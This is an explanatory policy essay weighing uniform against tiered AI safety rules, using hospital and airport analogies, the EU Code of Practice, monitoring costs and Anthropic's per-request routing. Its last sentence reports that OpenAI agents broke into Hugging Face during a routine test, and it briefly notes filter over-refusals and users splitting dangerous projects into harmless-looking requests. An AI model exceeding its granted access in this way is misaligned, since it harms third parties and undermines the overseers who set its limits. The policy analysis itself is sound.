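OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that it covers, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates the estimate by describing it as a fifth of a computing cluster. If a company spent 60% of its compute on running models and monitored half of that, monitoring would add 6% to its total.

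A 20% overhead grows with use, so it would burden small and large developers about equally. Other costs are no lower for a small company. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes more than four full-time employees (168 hours a week divided by 40), which OpenAI would hardly notice but which could double a start-up's staff. A small developer would also have to build or buy the detectors. OpenAI has said it won't pass the cost directly to its customers, but eWeek expects the cost to reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models.

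Monitoring every AI model could also overwhelm safety staff with false alarms, and they may then dismiss a real one. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the company Epic that predicted which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. But the tool also sorted patients by risk, so its failure is at least as much a warning about relying on tiers.

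Filters that apply to everyone block some legitimate requests. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests a day, 1,000 of them dangerous. A filter that stops 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the others would stop 900 dangerous requests a day and refuse about 100,000 legitimate ones. That many wrongful refusals may be acceptable if the filter keeps someone from making a biological weapon, but would not be justified just to prevent bad language.

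Uniform rules can also end up weak because everyone has to be able to meet them. If a small developer can afford $10,000 of precautions and a large one can afford $10 million, a single rule can require no more than $10,000 worth without driving the small developer out. California's AB 2013, for example, requires training-data summaries, which nobody expects to prevent a catastrophe. Hospitals largely avoided this problem because gloves were affordable and useful against the danger in question, and because hospitals kept stricter precautions for airborne infections.

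### Whether protection should depend on a risk score

Some people object to tiers even when the tiers save money. They think a person's basic protections shouldn't depend on an estimate of risk, because the estimate describes a group and may be wrong about the individual.

Airport profiling is an example. Security staff unpacked and repacked the carry-on bags of Charles Simonyi, then Microsoft's chief architect, on trip after trip. According to Chakrabarti and Strauss, he eventually realised that security wasn't especially tight and that the staff were interested only in him. He had done nothing to deserve this, and passing one search didn't spare him the next. The unfairness is worse if a profiling score depends on ethnicity or religion. The White House commission that recommended automated profiling in 1997 ruled out profiles based on such traits, and wanted some random searches so that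 no group would feel singled out.

The same objection applies to people whom a tiered law protects less. Someone who loses a job opportunity because a low-tier tool misread her CV has as much reason to want an explanation as someone rejected by a high-risk system. Martin Ebers makes a version of this argument when he says that rights don't fit on a scale from low to high risk.

Defenders of tiers reply that uniform treatment can be worse for everyone. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* discusses police who frisked people for weapons with little regard for how likely each person was to have one. They frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. If they had frisked only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon, they could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks, particularly of minorities. Courts have largely left open whether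 authorities must adopt a more efficient method when it would reduce such disparities.

This reply is convincing about unnecessary searches, though it assumes that risk estimates are good and that people aren't trying to get around the system. It also shows that uniform treatment and fair treatment can differ. A city that frisked everyone would treat people equally but weaken their civil liberties.

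The two sides conflict less if a law separates a right from the effort spent enforcing it. Everyone could have the same right to complain, to learn the reason for a decision and to sue over discrimination, while inspectors spent most of their time on the systems that could do the most damage. The objection remains strong against a tier that takes such a right away, but it is much weaker against inspecting some software more often, because software has no claim to equal treatment.

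### When these cases favour uniform rules

Universal precautions made sense because staff couldn't tell which patients were carriers and because gloves were cheap. If a quick, reliable blood test had existed for every patient, hospitals might have kept limiting precautions to known carriers. If the precaution had been a ventilated room instead of gloves, they would have had to. AI developers often can't reliably tell which frontier models are dangerous, but their strongest safeguards are expensive, so the hospital example mostly supports uniform use of the cheaper ones.

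In the airport research, sorting also loses value when people can learn how it works and change their behaviour faster than the authorities can change the profile. Uniform checks do better when the authorities get many chances and don't know the risks well, and worse when the first mistake could be a disaster and the risk estimates are good. A company with strong evidence that one of its models can break into well-defended systems shouldn't spread its monitoring evenly over all its models for the sake of fairness.

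A uniform rule is also easier to justify if it imposes little burden until something goes wrong. This is clearly true of incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and liability for harms that a company can afford to pay for. It is less clear for monitoring. When monitoring adds 20% overhead, it is reasonable for OpenAI to start at Sol's level, but if better detectors cut the overhead to 1%, it would be hard to justify leaving any model that can use tools unmonitored.

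## Combining a common minimum with tiers

Hospitals use gloves with every patient and keep ventilated rooms for a few. WHO similarly sets core requirements for laboratories, with two stricter tiers above them. A common minimum limits the damage when someone puts a dangerous item in a low tier, because the item still has some protection, but it doesn't make the sorting more accurate. Other designs are meant to improve the sorting or reduce the harm from mistakes and gaming. Several appear in the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of meeting their duties under the AI Act.

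### Safety margins and doubtful cases

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk. Companies that sign it define their own risk tiers for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached. Companies also outline the safeguards each tier would need and estimate when one of their models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

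When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to include a safety margin. The margin allows for abilities that improve after the test, tests that don't reveal everything a model can do, and safeguards that people find ways around.

Adding a safety margin to a tier's cutoff makes under-classification less likely but places more harmless models in the upper tier. Suppose a hypothetical test where a model is dangerous if its true score is 70 or more, and measured scores vary around the true one with a standard deviation of five points. Without a margin, a model with a true score of exactly 70 would be placed in the lower tier half the time. If the company lowers the upper tier's cutoff to 60, that happens only about 2% of the time. But a harmless model with a true score of 55, which would almost never have been placed in the upper tier before, is now placed there 16% of the time.

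This calculation requires knowing how far off the test tends to be. In one area, Anthropic had only observations and rough predictions to support its old sixfold buffer. The Code avoids the problem by requiring only an "appropriate" margin, so a company under commercial pressure can choose a narrow one. Caputo and colleagues would make that harder by requiring more evidence to shrink a buffer in the higher tiers.

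A related rule is that doubt about an item's risk moves it to a higher tier. Under the Code, a company that searches for a qualified outside evaluator and can't find one has to count the missing evidence as extra uncertainty about the risk. Anthropic adopted a version of the rule at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, when it promised a sabotage report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold for automated research. The rule is workable when the higher tier requires a report that may prove unnecessary, but not when it requires a safeguard that nobody can yet provide.

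The Code also lets a company skip outside evaluation and some reporting for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than an earlier reference model on simple tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. Here, too, the company must leave a wide margin for error. This option reduces over-classification. Repeated small increases could add up if each model served as the reference for the next, so the Code requires a new reference model to have gone through the full assessment itself. Models already on the market when the Code came out don't have to meet that requirement unless someone has good reason to think their risks unacceptable.

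### Random checks

Margins help only with items that somebody measures. Random checks target items nobody would otherwise look at, but they seem rare in AI policy. The closest equivalent in the Code applies to the upper tier, where companies must give the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of a model's behaviour from each relevant test. This prevents a company from showing only flattering examples, but five is very few. If a model did something worrying in 10% of its answers, five samples would include at least one such answer 41% of the time. At 1%, they would include one only 5% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples and would often need to do so.

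Random checks on low-tier items can deter false claims as well as detect them. Suppose a provider saves $200,000 by wrongly claiming an exemption, and inspectors examine 2% of exempt systems each year. Even if an inspection always uncovers a false claim, the fine would have to exceed $10 million to make the claim unprofitable over a single year. Inspecting 10% of systems would lower that threshold to $2 million. A small provider couldn't pay either fine, so checking small providers more often might work better than threatening them with larger penalties.

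The burden falls mostly on honest providers, who have to answer questions about harmless products. A short initial review would reduce it, with a full examination only if something seemed wrong.

### Duties that rise gradually

In the earlier example, a developer that built more than 100 units had to pay 30 to comply, and each unit earned 2. A developer that wanted to build 110 units therefore stopped at 100, while one that wanted 120 built them all and complied.

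The duties could instead rise gradually, adding 1 to the cost for each extra unit until they reach the full 30. Growing would then always pay, because an extra unit still earns 2. Where the rise begins matters a great deal, though. Assume, as before, that each unit does one unit of harm and full compliance halves the harm, and that partial compliance prevents a proportionate share:

| When the duties apply | Harm from the first developer | Harm from the second developer |
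|---|---|---|
| In full above 100 units | 100 (builds 100) | 60 (builds 120) |
| Gradually from 100 to 130 units | 92 (builds 110) | 80 (builds 120) |
| Gradually from 70 to 100 units | 55 (builds 110) | 60 (builds 120) |

Starting the increase at the old threshold removes the reason to shrink but weakens protection for the larger product, so total harm goes up. Starting it lower avoids that but imposes some duties on products between 70 and 100 units that previously had none. The increase also has to be gradual. If the full cost of 30 were added over fewer than 15 units, each additional unit would cost more than it earned, and some developers would stop growing their products at the point where the increase begins.

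The Code makes several duties gradual. A company runs quick automated tests at points it chooses in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or the model is released more widely, and assesses the model more deeply if the results warrant it. It can also strengthen security in stages as a model becomes more capable. Anthropic suggests that it might need earlier or more easily measured thresholds below its threshold for automated research, with less demanding versions of the same safeguards. That would ease the pressure Holden Karnofsky described, since no single announcement would commit the company to the full safeguards at once.

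Some duties are hard to divide into steps. A company either has an outside evaluator or doesn't, and half a security fence gives little protection. Having many small steps also leads to more disputes about which step a model has reached.

### Thresholds with a review date

Even a well-placed threshold goes out of date. Under the Code, companies review their safety frameworks at least once a year and update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed. Serious incidents, new tools or a change in how people use the model can require an earlier update. Caputo and colleagues would also reclassify released models when the threat changes, for example if someone finds a new way around safeguards. Retesting every old model would be expensive, so they suggest grouping similar models and testing a representative of each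 group.

Companies can review their own tiers more easily than governments can review a law. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter recommended updating it regularly, such as every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. Better algorithms could make a fixed compute threshold far too high within two years, but the experts were more worried that the threshold of 10^25 operations would soon cover hundreds of models, many of them behind the frontier. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

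A scheduled review, such as the yearly one in SB 53, also doesn't guarantee a change. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body develop a definition that is based on dangerous capabilities and changes as AI does.

Legislators could make inaction harder by writing scheduled changes into the law. For example, a compute threshold might fall by a set proportion each year unless the regulator published reasons for keeping it. If officials were too busy or too nervous to decide, the threshold would fall anyway and some models could be over-classified. That is the safer error for a duty to notify, but it is expensive for heavier duties. Each review would also give companies another chance to lobby, and the changing threshold would make it harder for developers to plan training runs that take many months.

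### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Another approach is to sort the companies that build AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, suggests covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. The rules would apply to the developer's risky activities as a whole, including some not tied to a particular model, such as guarding secret algorithms and watching for saboteurs on the staff.

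Covering developers based on their spending takes away most of the reward for shrinking or splitting models. A developer gains nothing by stopping a training run just short of 10^26 operations, because its spending has already brought it under the rules. It also gains nothing by replacing one large model with dozens of small ones that each stay below a compute threshold but might be just as dangerous working in parallel. Nobody has to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. The developer could report regularly on any major new abilities it has found, and file an extra report whenever it makes an especially risky decision.

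Ball and Ramakrishnan are also wary of using dangerous abilities as the trigger for regulation, because developers would then have a reason not to test for them. A trigger based on spending applies regardless of test results.

A company that spends $1.8 billion could still split itself into two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. Banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, for example when the same owners control them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these would work even better here, because only five to ten American companies build frontier AI and an attempt to evade the rules would be obvious. Relabelling expenses might be harder to spot. A company could describe general AI research as work on a narrow product, and inspectors would have to understand the research to object.

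American regulators already treat many banks and insurers this way, partly because financial products change quickly. SB 53 is a hybrid, with both compute and revenue tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider combining a model-based trigger with company-wide duties a sensible intermediate step.

A $1 billion trigger would miss most developers of models well behind the frontier, even if those models could help many people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and write that they "do not have any very good answer". They think strict controls on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they favour heavy investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient. Their proposal therefore needs a common minimum more than most tiered schemes do.

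### Written safety arguments

A policy that sorts companies must also specify what the covered ones have to do. One option is to require a written argument, often called a safety case, in which the developer chooses its own safeguards and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic replaced its lists of future safeguards with this kind of argument.

The Code requires something close to this before a model goes on the market. The company must justify its conclusion in detail, describe how it decided to go ahead, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Stating those conditions is especially useful because it gives a regulator something specific to watch. For example, if a company argues that its model is safe because the model can't run code, that justification no longer holds once the model gains that ability.

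The usefulness of such an argument depends on who judges it. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that safety assessments rest on choices about what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. Companies make these choices but don't have to disclose them as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public classification that would make them visible without requiring every company to make the same ones. This would make safety arguments easier to compare, but someone would still have to judge whether each was good enough.

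The EU has begun using its powers to check on model providers. The AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A shortage of staff may limit these checks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

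Safety arguments suit only a small upper tier because checking them takes a lot of expert time. If, hypothetically, three experts needed two months to check one report, 15 companies that each submitted two reports a year would keep 15 experts busy. A hundred companies would need 100 experts, who would be very hard to hire.

The problem is more basic in the United States, where, according to the advocacy group ARI, no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. ARI also says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. One proposal, described in Lawfare, would create a self-regulatory organisation, supervised by a government agency, whose rules would bind all frontier developers. The organisation could probably attract experts more easily than a government office. Critics worry that the industry would control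 it, and the proposal relies on careful governance rules to prevent that.

Anthropic's conditions for outside reviewers are a reasonable starting point. A reviewer may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its income shouldn't depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. It sees the report with almost nothing removed and publishes its disagreements. But these conditions apply only to reviews Anthropic's policy calls for. The policy's yearly outside check covers whether the company followed its procedures, and a company can do that and still reach the wrong conclusion.

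Rules can also combine a list of measures with room for companies to argue for alternatives. The Code lists security measures, such as encrypting a model's weights, and lets a company use a different measure if it explains how the alternative achieves the same aim. Inspectors can check ordinary cases against the list and save their judgement for the exceptions. Caputo and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators might require protection against theft of the weights whatever it costs, while letting companies choose among other safeguards that reduce the risk enough. They see more reason for mandatory measures while the science is young, and also if regulators don't trust companies to weigh cost against risk.

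### Sorting requests and users

All the designs so far put a whole model or company in a tier, although most requests to even a very dangerous model are harmless. Anthropic now sorts individual requests. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was the most capable model it had made generally available when the model launched in June. Every request went through the same screening, which determined which model answered. Requests on some topics, including parts of cybersecurity, went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

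Anthropic also applies different safeguards to different users. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and was at first available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. This arrangement has continued through two updates. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic said it would judge applicants for looser safeguards by how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was.

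This mainly reduces over-classification. With one set of safeguards for the whole model, Anthropic would have to either withhold useful abilities from defenders or offer dangerous ones to everybody. Sending a request to a weaker model also makes a false alarm less harmful than a refusal would, because a student with an innocent question may still get a decent answer. That makes it reasonable to accept more false alarms, and Anthropic said it had deliberately set the safeguards to be cautious.

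Fable 5's safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure doesn't show how many of those sessions were harmless, and an average can hide a heavy burden on a few people. If security and biology made up 5% of sessions and the safeguards took effect in 80% of those, the overall average would be only 4%. Customers seem to have complained, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) said in September that the new version took steps to address their feedback on safeguards and data retention.

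Sorting errors remain when a common minimum is combined with tiers, and some become harder to see. A filter assesses a request by its wording and context, so someone can divide a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless. Catching this requires keeping records of what people ask and examining many requests together, which gives honest users less privacy.

Vetting errors are rarer than filter errors but potentially worse. A filter's mistake lets through one answer, but when a company approves the wrong organisation, or a criminal steals an approved user's account, the mistake can affect every answer until somebody notices. Vetting can also exclude an independent researcher who is as careful as a large laboratory but has no institution to vouch for her. A company that decides who counts as a legitimate defender also has considerable power over who can defend themselves.

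The weaker model needs its own safety assessment. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, so requests that were too risky for Fable went to a model that was still very capable. As each generation improves, the previous top model becomes the fallback, and the company has to check that it is still weak enough to handle those requests safely.

Screening requests also does not address two dangers that come from the model itself. First, Fable and Mythos share one set of weights, so anyone who stole the weights would get the model without the filters around it. Security therefore has to match what the model can do with its safeguards removed, however restricted the public version is. Second, a model can cause harm while working on a request that no filter would have reason to stop, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a routine test.
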